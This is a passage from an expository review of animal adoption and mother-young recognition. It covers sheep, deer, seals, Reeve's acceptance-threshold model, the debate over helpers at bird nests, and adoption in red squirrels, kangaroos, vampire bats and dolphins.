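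Poindron and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a ewe's own lamb lacks its usual smell. They took each lamb from its mother, all of them experienced, for 20 minutes after birth. They scrubbed some lambs in warm water, put others in a wire cage in the mother's pen so that she could not lick them, and did both to a third group. Four hours later, all 10 ewes with a washed lamb accepted it, as did 11 of the 12 with a caged lamb, but only 8 of the 15 with a lamb that had been both washed and caged.

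Among the ewes that still accepted their own lamb, 3 of the 8 in the combined group rejected both strange lambs they met, compared with 24 of 31 in the other groups. This suggests that amniotic fluid has two opposing effects on fostering, making a newborn attractive to any ewe giving birth but also carrying the individual smell she later uses to tell strange lambs from her own. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, because the proportion of selective ewes did not differ significantly between the groups.

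Almost half of the mothers in the combined group rejected a lamb that was related to them, needed milk and had been in view for hours. As explanations of what guides a mother's behavior, the kin and role hypotheses both predict that she would accept the lamb if she could still identify it or detect its need by other means. The cue hypothesis fits better, provided that "infant cues" include a smell the mother has to learn. Kinship still explains why ewes would evolve to rely on a learned smell, since the lamb in front of a ewe just after she gives birth is nearly always hers.

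A mother can also bond with young of another species through a learned cue. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* reports that the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick had goats foster 21 newborn lambs and sheep foster 18 newborn kids. Sheep and goats are among the most selective mothers known, but they select individual young, so a ewe that would butt away her sister's lamb can raise a kid.

### Mothers that recognise their young less well

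Female fallow deer seem unable to pick out their own fawns by voice. In *Mother-Young Recognition in an Ungulate Hider Species*, Torriani, Vannoni and McElligott (2006) studied deer on two Swiss farms. They first tested a statistical method for identifying the caller, which matched 82% of adult females' calls to the right animal but only 32% of fawns' calls. With 12 animals in each set, guessing would be right about 8% of the time, so a fawn's call carries some information about who is calling, but not much.

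The team then played calls to 12 mother–fawn pairs that had lost contact in their enclosure, about two hours after the fawn had last suckled. Fawns reacted more often to their own mother's calls than to another female's, but mothers reacted about equally often to the calls of their own fawn and a strange one. The fawns were 7–10 weeks old, months before weaning, so the mothers probably weren't ignoring the calls because they had stopped providing milk.

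A mother's failure to discriminate doesn't prove that she can't recognise her fawn, a distinction that Liebert and Starks (2004) draw in *The action component of recognition systems*. Torriani and colleagues counted a turn of the head towards the loudspeaker as a reaction, and a mother might look up at a strange fawn's call while knowing that the fawn isn't hers. But since the calls differ so little between fawns, she probably can't tell them apart.

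They attribute the result to how fawns avoid predators. For the first two or three weeks, a fallow fawn lies hidden and mostly silent. Its mother returns to roughly the right place and calls, and the fawn comes out to suckle. She has little chance to learn its voice, which also deepens as it grows, but the fawn has good reason to learn hers, because leaving cover for the wrong female is dangerous. Lambs and reindeer calves, by contrast, follow their mothers soon after birth and mix with other young, and in both species mother and young recognise each other's calls.

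Fallow deer mothers are still selective about nursing and check a fawn by smell before letting it suckle, although other females' fawns sometimes steal milk once a mother has started to nurse her own. If mule deer also check fawns by smell, this could help explain why they approach the recorded cries of other species.

In northern fur seals, the difference between mother and young is reversed. Liebert and Starks describe playback experiments in which mothers and pups recognised each other's voices, but pups responded to the wrong female more often than mothers responded to the wrong pup. A hungry pup may gain milk by trying a stranger, whereas a mother that feeds the wrong pup wastes hers. Either pattern is easy to explain after the fact by what each animal stands to gain or lose, so such explanations need testing on species whose behaviour isn't already known.

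Not all hoofed mammals with mobile young become as selective as sheep. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a study in which zebu cows nursed and protected other cows' calves during the first 120 days after giving birth.

### When accepting strangers is the best rule

A mother that relies on imperfect cues can reject more strangers only by also rejecting more of her own young. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve modelled how animals should balance the errors of accepting strangers and rejecting their own young. His models concern an acceptance threshold, which is how much a young animal can differ from what the carer expects before she rejects it.

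Suppose that a mother gives each youngster she meets a difference score, *x*, which is higher the less it resembles her own young. In the simplest version, where she can accept any number of young, she should accept a youngster as long as

$$P_{\text{other}}\, f_{\text{other}}(x)\, C_{\text{accept}} < P_{\text{own}}\, f_{\text{own}}(x)\, C_{\text{reject}}$$

Here *P* is the share of her encounters with each group, strangers or her own young, and *f*(*x*) is how common the score *x* is within that group. *C*<sub>accept</sub> is the loss from accepting a stranger, and *C*<sub>reject</sub> is the loss from rejecting her own. The left side is the expected loss from accepting a youngster with that score, and the right side is the expected loss from rejecting it. The threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal.

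For example, let the scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for her own young and on 2 for strangers. The ratio of *f*<sub>other</sub> to *f*<sub>own</sub> is then *e*<sup>2*x*−2</sup>, and solving for the threshold gives

$$x^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{own}}\, C_{\text{reject}}}{P_{\text{other}}\, C_{\text{accept}}}\right)$$

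If strangers make up 5% of encounters and rejecting her own young is ten times as harmful as accepting a stranger, the fraction in brackets is (0.95 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 1) = 190. Half of its natural logarithm is about 2.6, so the threshold is about 3.6. The table compares this with other cases.

| Strangers' share of encounters | Cost of rejecting own young ÷ cost of accepting a stranger | Threshold | Strangers accepted | Own young rejected |
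|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.5 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10 | 3.6 | 95% | 0.01% |

The mother can tell her young from strangers equally well in all four rows, because the distributions of scores are the same. Yet under the best rule she accepts 16% of strangers in the first row and 95% in the last. An observer of the last row would probably conclude that she couldn't recognise her own young.

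In that last case, a mother with no threshold would be at little selective disadvantage. If she has 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with strangers, and loses one unit for each stranger she accepts, she loses 50 units by accepting everyone. With the best threshold she loses about 49, a saving of only 2.5%, which even a small loss from checking each youngster could cancel. Being too strict would be far worse, because with a threshold of 1 she would turn away about 151 of 950 approaches by her own young and lose about 1,500 units.

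When strangers are as common as a mother's own young, and accepting a stranger is as harmful to her as rejecting her own, accepting every infant would lose her 500 units per 1,000 encounters, while the best threshold would lose her 159. This would roughly explain why ewes are strict, since they live in flocks where many lambs of similar age mix. Where strange young are rare, adoption can be an error that the best available rule permits. Each such adoption harms the mother, but any stricter rule would harm her more on average.

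A better cue changes this conclusion. If strangers' scores centred on 4 instead of 2, a mother in the last case would accept only about 25% of strangers, and her loss would fall from about 49 units to 17. Rarity therefore favours loose acceptance mainly when the available cues are poor or take a lot of time or effort to use. A mother may also do best by using a loose threshold for one decision and a strict one for another, as fallow deer seem to do with voices and smells.

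### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that a mother either accepts or rejects a youngster, although real care comes in degrees. It also assumes that she has the same amount to lose at every encounter. But a second adopted youngster may take more from her than the first, and a mother whose own young have died may lose less by accepting a stranger. For example, strange pups are common on the crowded beaches of northern elephant seals, so the model seems to predict that mothers will be strict about which pups they accept, but a female that has lost her own pup may have less reason to be.

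The mother also needs something to compare a youngster with. Ord (2011) applies Reeve's models to recognising one's own species and notes that they assume a template, a set of expected cues that an animal has learned or inherited. A ewe has no template for her lamb's smell until she has learned it, so during the sensitive period she can't judge how much another lamb's smell differs from it. She may therefore accept an orphan during this period, even though she will later be very strict about which lambs she accepts.

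The threshold is best only for the conditions under which it evolved, unless the animal can adjust it. Liebert and Starks suggest that some forest birds may tolerate brood parasites because the parasites reached their habitat too recently for a defence to evolve. They also point out that biologists often can't measure the harm from recognition errors or the distributions of cues well enough to calculate the best threshold. Biologists can more easily test whether the threshold moves in the predicted direction when conditions change.

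Such tests have mostly supported the model. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's work and found 45 that derived predictions from it. The results agreed with the predictions in about 80% of these papers and agreed in part in another 11%. Honeybee guards, for example, let in more bees from other colonies when nectar was plentiful and robbery did less harm.

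This only modestly supports applying the model to mothers. Reeve co-wrote the review, and more than half of the data-driven papers were on insects and less than a tenth on mammals. Only 8% of the papers on kin recognition dealt with parent–offspring recognition. In one test with parents, a researcher clipped the wings of common waxbill parents to make feeding chicks harder, and expected them to discriminate more against chicks whose gapes he had recoloured. The recoloured chicks survived about as well as the others.

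Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, drop the assumption that cues are fixed. In their model, the carer and her own young both invest in accurate recognition, while a stranger invests in confusing her. If all three invest something, the probability that she favours her own young is

$$p = \frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}} + \Delta_{\text{stranger}}}$$

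where Δ<sub>own</sub> is what her own young gain if she chooses correctly and Δ<sub>stranger</sub> is what the stranger gains if she doesn't. If a stray would die without her care, it might gain three times as much from a mistake as her own young would lose. She would then choose correctly only a quarter of the time.

The carer's stake doesn't appear in the formula. If she has more to gain from accuracy, she invests more in it, but her young then reduce their effort by the same amount. This result depends on the particular penalties that Sheehan and Reeve assume, and it fails if her young have so little at stake that they make no effort. Still, the model is a more exact version of Pierotti's argument that strays should usually win such contests because they have more to lose than the adults.

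Neither model easily explains why animals adopt young that look very different from their own. If the young of another species had scores centred on 6, the mother in the example with a threshold of 3.6 would accept fewer than 1% of them, even though she accepts 95% of strangers of her own species. A capuchin that carries a marmoset may be responding to a few features that the two infants share, such as clinging and calling, or she may have had no occasion to learn what her own infant is like. She is probably not applying a loose version of a test that compares the marmoset with a baby capuchin in every respect.

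## Whether helpers at bird nests are selected to help or merely respond to begging

Helpers at the nest are birds that feed other birds' chicks. A mother that feeds a strange chick may have mistaken it for her own, but many helpers have never bred and so have no young to confuse it with. Most helpers are grown offspring that have stayed in their parents' territory and feed their younger siblings, but in some species helpers are often unrelated to the chicks.

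By the 1980s, the usual explanation for helping was that helpers make up for their own reduced reproduction by raising relatives. In 1987 the biologists Ian Jamieson and John Craig argued that helping might need no such explanation, because the birds might simply be responding to begging.

### Feeding as a by-product of staying at home

Ligon and Stacey set out Jamieson and Craig's argument before replying to it. In species with helpless chicks, adults tend to feed any gaping, calling mouth near them. Young birds that leave home early seldom encounter begging chicks until they have their own. If something keeps them at home, they live beside their parents' next brood, hear it beg and feed it. Jamieson and Craig inferred that cooperative species had evolved a habit of staying at home, and that feeding followed without selection for helping.

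In many species, nonbreeding birds feed begging chicks, and some of these birds are too young for breeding hormones to have prepared them to do so. Birds also sometimes feed the young of other species. The success of cuckoos and cowbirds is the best evidence that a response to begging can persist even though it sometimes benefits only another species' young, because the hosts gain nothing from raising them.

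But if helping wastes effort, we might expect selection to remove it. Jamieson answered in 1989 that feeding begging chicks is so important to parents that selection will nearly always maintain the response. A bird that responded less readily might save effort as a helper but lose chicks as a parent. This answer assumes that selection cannot easily weaken the response in helpers without also weakening it in parents. A rule such as "feed chicks only after mating" would prevent wasted helping while preserving parental care, and male mice have something like it, since they stop attacking pups about when their own litter is due.

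According to Washington University in St. Louis, Botero and his colleagues later asked whether birds evolved the ability to live in family groups before they evolved helping. That order would fit Jamieson and Craig's account of how helping began. But Jamieson and Craig also made the stronger claim that selection has not acted on helping since, and they called for "a complete departure" from explanations based on its benefits.

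### Unpaired finches in the Galápagos

One of the best cases for misdirected care came four years earlier, from cactus finches on the island of Daphne Major. Price, Millington and Grant describe it in *Helping at the Nest in Darwin's Finches as Misdirected Parental Care*. A drought in 1977 killed more females than males. In January 1979, 69 of the 90 adults were male, and 60% of the males had no mate. Observers watched 11 nests for a full day each and saw at least one extra male feeding chicks at every nest. All the helpers were unpaired adults with their own territories. They averaged 5 visits a day to a nest, compared with 24 by the father and 22 by the mother.

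Price and colleagues took misdirected care as their null hypothesis and looked for evidence of a benefit that would let them reject it:

- Kinship: only one of 58 young with a known birthplace had settled next to its parents, but nine of the 11 cases of helping involved neighbours. Sons copy their father's song, yet one helper with the rarer of the island's two songs fed chicks at three nests where the father sang the commoner one.
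- Practice: at least five of the helpers had already bred.
- Hidden paternity: all of the more than 200 matings that observers saw were between established mates.
- Future mates: only two females from the watched nests survived to breed, and neither paired with a known helper.

They also found no sign that helping did harm. By March 1980, 10 of the 11 helpers had mates, compared with 20 of the 29 unpaired males not known to have helped. If helping made no difference, helpers would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence of a benefit, but it is too small to rule one out.

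The helpers fed chicks almost only in the nest. Observers saw more than 1,000 feedings of young that had left it, and only one was by a male other than the father. Price and colleagues took this as further evidence that helping had no advantage. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of Jamieson and Craig's view, since these fledglings still depended on adults for food and presumably still begged. Perhaps a nest is easier to find again than a moving fledgling. The parents may also have kept helpers from feeding fledglings, since they usually chased helpers when they met them away from the nest.

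### Origin and present function

Ligon and Stacey accepted Jamieson and Craig's account of how helping began, but argued that selection has since shaped it in some species. Once young birds were feeding chicks at home, those that gained from it could leave more descendants, and selection could then adjust when and whom they fed.

In 1991 Stephen Emlen, H. Kern Reeve, Paul Sherman and Peter Wrege replied similarly to Jamieson. Sherman had already distinguished four levels at which biologists explain behaviour: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolutionary origin and its present effect on fitness. Explanations at different levels don't compete with one another.

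This reply shows that begging triggering feeding doesn't rule out a function for helping, but it doesn't show that helping has one. Jamieson and Craig's claim that selection has not shaped helping is a claim about fitness, so it does compete with the adaptive explanations. Only evidence from particular species can decide between them.

In 1989 the evidence that helpers increase the number of surviving young was mixed. Ligon and Stacey listed three species, including the pygmy nuthatch, in which groups with helpers raised no more young than pairs without them. In others, such as the acorn woodpecker, groups with more helpers raised more young, but a good territory could produce both more helpers and more chicks. They thought the strongest evidence that food from helpers keeps more young alive came from two species that nest in colonies, the pied kingfisher and the white-fronted bee-eater.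 They also warned that finding helpers at the nests of relatives is weak evidence for kin selection, because a bird that lives with its family has no one else to help.

The disagreement also depends on how much helping harms the helper. McDonald (2014), in *Cooperative breeding beyond kinship*, calls misdirected care an unlikely explanation because feeding chicks nearly always takes energy. But energy matters to selection only if spending it reduces survival or reproduction. Ligon and Stacey knew of only one species in which helping might have reduced the helper's own reproductive success. An unpaired finch with no prospect of breeding that season may lose very little by feeding its neighbours' chicks. McDonald's objection is stronger for species in which helpers work hard for months or give up chances to breed.

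Koenig and Mumme proposed looking for signs that selection has "fine-tuned" helping. If birds help in some circumstances and refuse in others in ways that suit their own interests, a general response to begging is not enough to explain their behaviour.

### Birds that hear begging and don't feed

Acorn woodpeckers provide evidence that helpers don't merely respond to begging. They live in groups in which several adults may breed, and everyone usually helps at a single nest. Ligon and Stacey report that birds that joined a group after the eggs were laid, and so couldn't be parents, did not feed the chicks. Koenig later confirmed this by experiment. These newcomers lived near begging chicks, just as the other group members did. They sometimes even killed young birds when this could lead the group to nest again.

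Differences in how often birds feed chicks are harder to interpret. *Individual Contributions to Cooperative Nest Care in the Acorn Woodpecker* (Mumme, Koenig and Pitelka, 1990) reports 1,520 hours of feeding observations at 50 nests in California. Breeding females aged two or more made about 4.4 feeding visits an hour, while one-year-old nonbreeding females made 2.3. For males, the figures were 3.0 and 2.1. Breeding status, not age, explained the difference. Breeders may feed more because the chicks could be theirs. But nonbreeders also spend more time away looking for vacant territories, so they may feed less because they hear less begging.

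These helpers also incubated eggs, which don't beg, though one-year-old nonbreeders sat for only about 3–4% of the time. Jamieson and Craig could reply that birds also respond automatically to eggs. But they would then need several such responses to explain helping, and these still wouldn't explain the newcomers' refusals.

White-fronted bee-eaters are the best example of birds choosing whom to help. They nest in colonies and live in family clans, where several pairs may have chicks at once. In *The role of kinship in helping decisions among white-fronted bee-eaters*, Emlen and Wrege (1988) used five years of records from birds in Kenya whose family trees they knew. Of the birds that could have helped, 44% did not. Many of these were "in-laws" that had joined the clan by pairing with a member and had no relatives among the chicks. Birds were also less likely to help if they had a mate or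 had worked hard in the preceding weeks.

Helpers chose the closest relatives available in 108 of the 115 cases where they had a choice of nests with chicks that differed in relatedness to them. If they had picked at random between two nests each time, they would have done so in only about 57 cases.

A bee-eater doesn't need to measure relatedness to favour kin. It could remember the adults that raised it or the birds it grew up with, and help at their nests. It might also spend more time near close relatives and so hear their chicks more often, which would produce some kin bias without the bird choosing whom to help. But greater exposure alone seems unlikely to explain 94% of cases, or why in-laws living in the clan so often failed to help.

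Once a bee-eater had chosen a nest to help at, its relatedness to the chicks did not affect how often it fed them. Emlen and Wrege point out that one would expect this if a helper does best by giving all its help to its closest relatives and none to the rest. The finding would also fit a two-step process, in which a bird chooses where to help based on kinship and the chicks' begging then affects how much food it brings. Their results don't test the second step.

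### Whether more begging brings more food

Sociable weavers, small southern African birds that build huge communal nests with many separate chambers, allow a test of that step. In *Begging and feeding responses vary with relatedness and sex of provisioners* (2022), Fortuna, D'Amelio and colleagues recorded 54 broods four days after the first chick hatched. They counted begging calls in the first 20 seconds after each bird arrived with food, then timed how long that bird took to return with more.

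Fathers returned more than a minute and a half sooner for about every 43 extra calls they had heard. Fortuna and colleagues found no such effect in helpers, whatever their sex or relatedness to the chicks. Half-siblings and other second-degree relatives heard 10–15 more calls per visit than full siblings, but they did not return sooner.

This result is at most weak evidence against Jamieson and Craig. Mothers didn't respond to extra begging either, so it doesn't show that helpers follow a different rule from parents. It also concerns the time to the next visit, whereas the original claim was that begging makes a bird feed in the first place. And the study was too small to rule out that female helpers responded as strongly as fathers did.

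The weavers are also unusual. Fortuna and colleagues list 14 earlier results from nine birds and one mammal, the meerkat. In all 14, helpers provided more food when the young begged more, were older or were more numerous. When experimenters increased begging, helpers provided more food in Arabian babblers, where most helpers are close relatives of the chicks, and in red-winged fairy-wrens and bell miners, where some helpers are not close relatives. Parents in these species responded too, so parents and helpers probably share at least part of the mechanism.

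Even so, a response to begging does little to show whether selection maintains helping. Helpers should feed chicks more when the chicks are hungry, whether they gain by raising siblings or by living in a larger group. Some other explanations predict indifference to begging. McDonald's example is that helpers feed chicks to show off to the rest of their group, and Fortuna and colleagues' is that helpers feed them in return for being allowed to stay. The weavers' behaviour could fit either explanation. Begging experiments can therefore help to distinguish between the proposed benefits of helping, but they are poor at showing whether helping has any benefit.

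### What help does for the breeders

A more direct approach is to measure whether closely related helpers do more good. Kerr, Morris and Walters (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness May Explain Some but Not All Benefits Derived from Helping*, searched the literature on birds and classified 114 articles:

| How the article treated relatedness | Measured only helpers' behaviour | Measured effects on breeders' survival or reproduction |
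|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 35 | 40 |
| Used an average or a single class of relatives | 12 | 5 |
| Compared helpers of different relatedness | 22 | 0 |

Nearly four decades after Jamieson and Craig, most evidence that kinship affects helping was still about how much birds helped, with very little about the effects of that help.

Kerr and colleagues used up to 41 years of records on red-cockaded woodpeckers at three sites in the southeastern United States to estimate how each additional helper affected eight measures of breeders' success, and how that effect changed with relatedness. Closer relatives had a more positive effect on six measures, including clutch size and whether a nest survived the egg stage, though the evidence for one of the six, the survival of breeding females, fell short of the study's statistical threshold. Unrelated male helpers were associated with lower survival of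 the breeding male, whom they might hope to replace.

These results agree with Hamilton's rule, but they don't show that related helpers caused all the differences. The closest relatives were usually grown offspring of the breeding pair, and a pair with grown offspring at home has already raised young successfully. Such a pair might lay more eggs even without its sons' help. Kerr and colleagues adjusted for the breeders' age and territory, but they had too few records per breeder to measure individual quality.

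The exception was the chance that an egg would produce a fledgling in a nest that escaped complete failure. Male helpers improved this chance by about the same amount whether or not they were related to the breeders. In this species, partial brood losses come mostly from unhatched eggs and starved chicks, so helpers probably improve the chance by incubating and feeding. Preliminary observations suggest that relatedness doesn't affect how often helpers do either.

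Jamieson and Craig set out to explain feeding, which here seems not to follow kinship. Kerr and colleagues instead favour the explanations that helpers help in return for being allowed to stay, or that they benefit from the larger group that results. A general response to chicks would produce the same pattern in males. Female helpers had no detectable effect on this measure. A general response doesn't obviously predict that, but females often visit other territories and may be at the nest less often.

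### Starlings that return help years later

Some benefits of helping may take so long to arrive that most studies would miss them. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, analysed 20 years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya, covering 410 nests, 563 helpers and more than 12,000 visits. These birds breed twice a year in groups of 7–60, each with up to seven breeding pairs.

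The starlings favoured relatives. An increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76% higher rate of helping. But 55% of the helping by females that had stayed in their birth group, and 62% of that by males, went to nonrelatives. A lack of relatives to help does not fully explain this, because on days when a bird could have helped either a relative or a nonrelative, it helped at a nonrelative's nest in about 39% of cases.

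The starlings did not help nonrelatives indiscriminately, as they might have if they were merely responding to begging. Earl and colleagues randomly reassigned the help given to nonrelatives among the birds that could have given it, and repeated this 5,000 times. Real helping was much more concentrated on particular partners than in these simulations. According to *Multiple benefits of alloparental care in a fluctuating environment*, some starlings also neither breed nor help in a given season, so the number of helpers at a nest can vary independently of group size.

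Most starlings switched between breeding and helping more than once in their lives. Earl and colleagues could have observed each bird helping the other in 528 pairs, and did in 142. The average gap between help given and help received was 272 days. After adjustment for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in reciprocating pairs than in others. This reciprocity was clear only among birds that had moved in from other groups. Females that stayed in their birth group never bred, so no other bird could return their help.

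These figures don't show that a starling helps because another bird helped it. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if the return help came at any time in the study, before or after the help it was meant to explain. Two birds that got on well, or that often moved around together, might help each other without either keeping track of past help. The researchers acknowledge that only experiments could identify the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, the birds' choices depend on who the parents are as well as on whether chicks are begging.

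Earl and colleagues also tested how much data they needed by repeating the analysis on parts of their records. Three breeding seasons were enough to detect the preference for relatives, but detecting reciprocal help took at least 27. Even after ten years, they would have detected only the preference for relatives. The finch study followed its helpers for little more than a year, so it could hardly have detected a benefit that came much later.

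### Why some helpers are choosy and others are not

Jamieson and Craig were probably right that helping can begin without selection for it. Parents and helpers respond to many of the same signals, and helping became common among the finches when a drought left many males without mates. But selection can then change which birds respond and to whom, as their critics argued. The woodpeckers that refuse to feed and the bee-eaters that choose close relatives are hard to explain without such selection.

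Selection can favor choosy helpers more strongly in some species than in others. A bee-eater in a clan with several active nests can gain a good deal by choosing which one to help. A young bird whose family has only one nest, where the chicks are nearly always its siblings, does almost as well by feeding whatever chicks are there.

McDonald cites evidence that birds distinguish kin from nonkin better in species where helping the wrong chicks does the helper more harm. For an unpaired finch, that harm was apparently slight. The surplus of males was also temporary, as the share of adult males without mates fell from 60% in January 1979 to 19% in March 1980. Selection therefore had little time to favour more selective finches, even if they would have done better.

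## Why mammals nurse and adopt unrelated young of their own species

The best evidence that kinship influences adoption in a mammal comes from red squirrels, which live alone on territories they defend all year. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) examined 19 years of records from the Yukon, Canada. Among 2,230 litters, they found five cases in which a female nursed another female's offspring until weaning, and each adopter was related to the young squirrel she took in.

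The squirrels' adoptions are easier to interpret because the species is solitary. In a social species, an adopter may benefit from living in a larger group, and most of the orphans she meets may be relatives. Adult red squirrels barely interact. Of the 54,785 behaviours the team recorded, only 307 were physical interactions between adults outside mating and family life, and all of these were chases of intruders.

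### Weighing an orphan against a litter

Gorrell and colleagues also counted refusals, which most records of adoption in the wild lack. They looked for nursing females that lived within 75 metres of an orphaned litter's mother and had given birth within 19 days of her. In 27 cases, all of these females were unrelated to the orphans (defined as a relatedness below 0.125), and none adopted. In seven cases, one of the females was a relative, and she adopted in five of them. If every available female had been equally likely to adopt, the chance that all five adopters would be relatives was about 1%.

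To apply Hamilton's rule, the researchers estimated a young squirrel's chance of surviving until the following spring, *P*<sub>x</sub>, in a litter of size *x*. An orphan that joins *x* other young gets a chance of *P*<sub>x+1</sub>, which is the benefit, *b*. But the adopter's own young each drop from *P*<sub>x</sub> to *P*<sub>x+1</sub>, so the cost is

$$c = 0.5\,x\,(P_x - P_{x+1})$$

The 0.5 is the adopter's relatedness to her own young. It appears because the benefit here is the orphan's survival, so both sides of the rule count surviving young, weighted by their relatedness to her.

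The published results imply that each extra littermate lowers a young squirrel's chance of survival by about 3.5 percentage points. For a female with three young, adopting an orphan would therefore reduce her inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 3 × 0.035, or about 0.053. The orphan would have about a 25% chance of surviving in her nest. If its relatedness to her is 0.125, *rb* is 0.125 × 0.25, or about 0.031, which is less than she would lose, so she should refuse.

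| Females | Own young | Relatedness to orphan | *rb* | *c* | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0 | Yes |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0 | Yes |
| Two | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0353 | 0.0351 | Yes |
| One | 4 | 0.368 | 0.078 | 0.070 | Yes |
| Two | 3 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.053 | No |

All seven females did what Hamilton's rule predicts, but some only by a tiny margin. If the true cost were 1% higher, the two females with two young each would have lost by adopting. The female with four young needed a relatedness of about 0.33 to break even. Her relatedness was at least 0.25 according to the family tree, which isn't enough, but 0.368 according to a genetic test, with a standard error of 0.158. The family tree traced only mothers, so the other females may also have been more closely related to the orphans than the table shows. That would make the adoptions more worthwhile, but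 it could also mean that the two refusals went against the rule.

The calculation also assumes that an orphan will certainly die unless a female adopts it. This is reasonable for the youngest adoptee, which was six days old, but less so for the other four, which were 43–63 days old and would normally have been weaned at about 70 days. According to the same calculation, the two adopters that had lost their own litters would have gained more by taking two orphans, but each took only one, possibly because the orphans' littermates were already dead. The preference for relatives is therefore much better established than the exact match with Hamilton's rule.

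### How a solitary squirrel might know its relatives

A female squirrel doesn't seem to check whether the young already in her nest are hers. When researchers moved newborns between nests, the foster young grew as fast as the females' own. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that a female instead recognises an orphan's mother as a relative before the mother dies.

She could do this by voice, because squirrels claim their territories with a loud call named a rattle. Shonfield, Gorrell and colleagues (2017), in *Using playback of territorial calls to investigate mechanisms of kin discrimination*, played rattles to 85 squirrels in 105 trials. In the planned test, the squirrels seemed to respond alike to relatives and non-relatives, although an earlier experiment had found a difference. When the researchers separated the recordings by how they had made them, squirrels distinguished close relatives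 from non-relatives, but only if the recorded squirrel had been provoked, for example by being in a trap. This finding needs repeating, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after the planned test found no such difference.

Adopters may not need to recognise kin, however. Shonfield and colleagues note that the adopters and the orphans' mothers were familiar with each other as well as closely related. One adopter was an older daughter of the orphan's mother. A rule such as "take in the young of a neighbour I grew up with" would produce the same adoptions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rearing unrelated females in one nest and seeing whether they later adopt each other's orphans, but this might take a long time because only five adoptions were seen in 19 years.

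Infant cues alone don't explain the squirrels' choices, because the orphans that unrelated neighbours ignored presumably looked, smelled and sounded much like those that relatives adopted. Cues could still explain the pattern if females never came across the orphans of non-relatives, which is possible because the squirrels keep to their own territories.

Kin selection may also have shaped the preference for relatives without acting much on adoption itself. Averaged over all 2,230 litters, the five adopters' net gains come to about 0.00006 per litter. On the same scale, an ordinary litter of four is worth about 0.5 to its mother. Selection on so small an average gain would be very weak. Red squirrels also sometimes share winter nests with relatives and give up territories to their offspring, so the preference for kin may have evolved mainly through those behaviours and carried over to orphans.

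### Kangaroos with the wrong young in the pouch

Kinship played no detectable part in the 11 adoptions among eastern grey kangaroos at Wilsons Promontory, Australia. King and colleagues found an average relatedness of 0.48 between mothers and their biological offspring, and of −0.03 between adopters and adoptees. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero when two animals share fewer gene variants than an average pair in the population.) The adoptees were 7–11 months old, when young kangaroos make trips out of the pouch. Those that survived to leave the pouch permanently suckled from their adoptive mothers for an average of about six months after adoption.

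In four of the adoptions, two pairs of mothers swapped young. A swap need not reduce either mother's number of descendants, since the other mother is still raising her offspring. But four other adopters' own pouch young disappeared. After another young had occupied her pouch, one of these mothers kicked her own away when it tried to follow her, and it is hard to see what she could have gained.

King and colleagues suspect that the mix-ups happen when something disturbs a group. A mother normally sniffs a young kangaroo before letting it into her pouch, but stopping to do so while the others flee could separate her from her own young. A stranger may pick up her smell once it is inside. This explanation is speculative, but it fits two findings. Adoption was more likely in years when more females carried large pouch young. And when the adoptee and the adopter's own young differed in age by more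 than a week, the adoptee was always older, so it might have reached the pouch first.

The team also knew of 12 orphans that no female adopted, and adult females were generally aggressive towards them. These orphans were 12–17 months old and had outgrown the pouch, so the aggression is only weak evidence that a mother would reject a younger orphan if she had time to check it by smell.

### Adopters that could probably tell

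Mistaken identity is much less likely when an adopter has known the infant's mother. Razik and colleagues kept vampire bats from three sites in Panama together in captivity. Two unrelated females, who came from sites 340 kilometres apart and had never met, began to groom each other. One became the other's main source of regurgitated blood. The recipient gave birth in August 2019 and died 19 days later, and her companion adopted the pup.

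The researchers sampled the colony's behaviour for 652 hours and compared the adopter with 20 other adult females before and after the death. She groomed the pup for 47 more seconds an hour and fed it for 15 more, the largest increases of any female. She also produced milk, though she had shown no sign of pregnancy. She groomed the pup for 52 seconds an hour but no other juvenile for more than 4, so she wasn't drawn to every young bat.

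There was only one orphan, so her bond with its mother may not explain why she adopted it. A female picked at random would have had a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest increase. In an older captive colony, females adopted unfamiliar pups whose mothers had died on the way to the laboratory. A bond may therefore influence which female adopts without being necessary for adoption. Captivity may also matter, since all the reported adoptions in this species happened in captivity, and more than 400 hours of observation in the wild revealed no allonursing.

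A female dolphin off Mikura Island in Japan adopted a calf although she had no known tie to its mother. Sakai, Kita and colleagues (2016), in *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate*, report that the mother died in a fishing net in May 2012, when the calf was about a month old. From June to September, they saw the calf on 18 days, always with the adopter, an eight-year-old who had probably never had a calf. The calf took up the suckling position on three of those days, and once they saw milk leaking from her.

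In five years of earlier records, researchers never saw the two females interact socially, and the two associated no more often than chance would predict. Their estimated relatedness was −0.086, but the adoptive female could still have been related to the calf through its father. The calf grew thinner than others of its age, and after 102 days the researchers saw the adoptive female only without it. Sakai and colleagues think the calf may have started the relationship, as the whale calf adopted by a dolphin in Polynesia may have done. In captivity, orphaned dolphins have caused females to produce milk by repeatedly trying to suckle.

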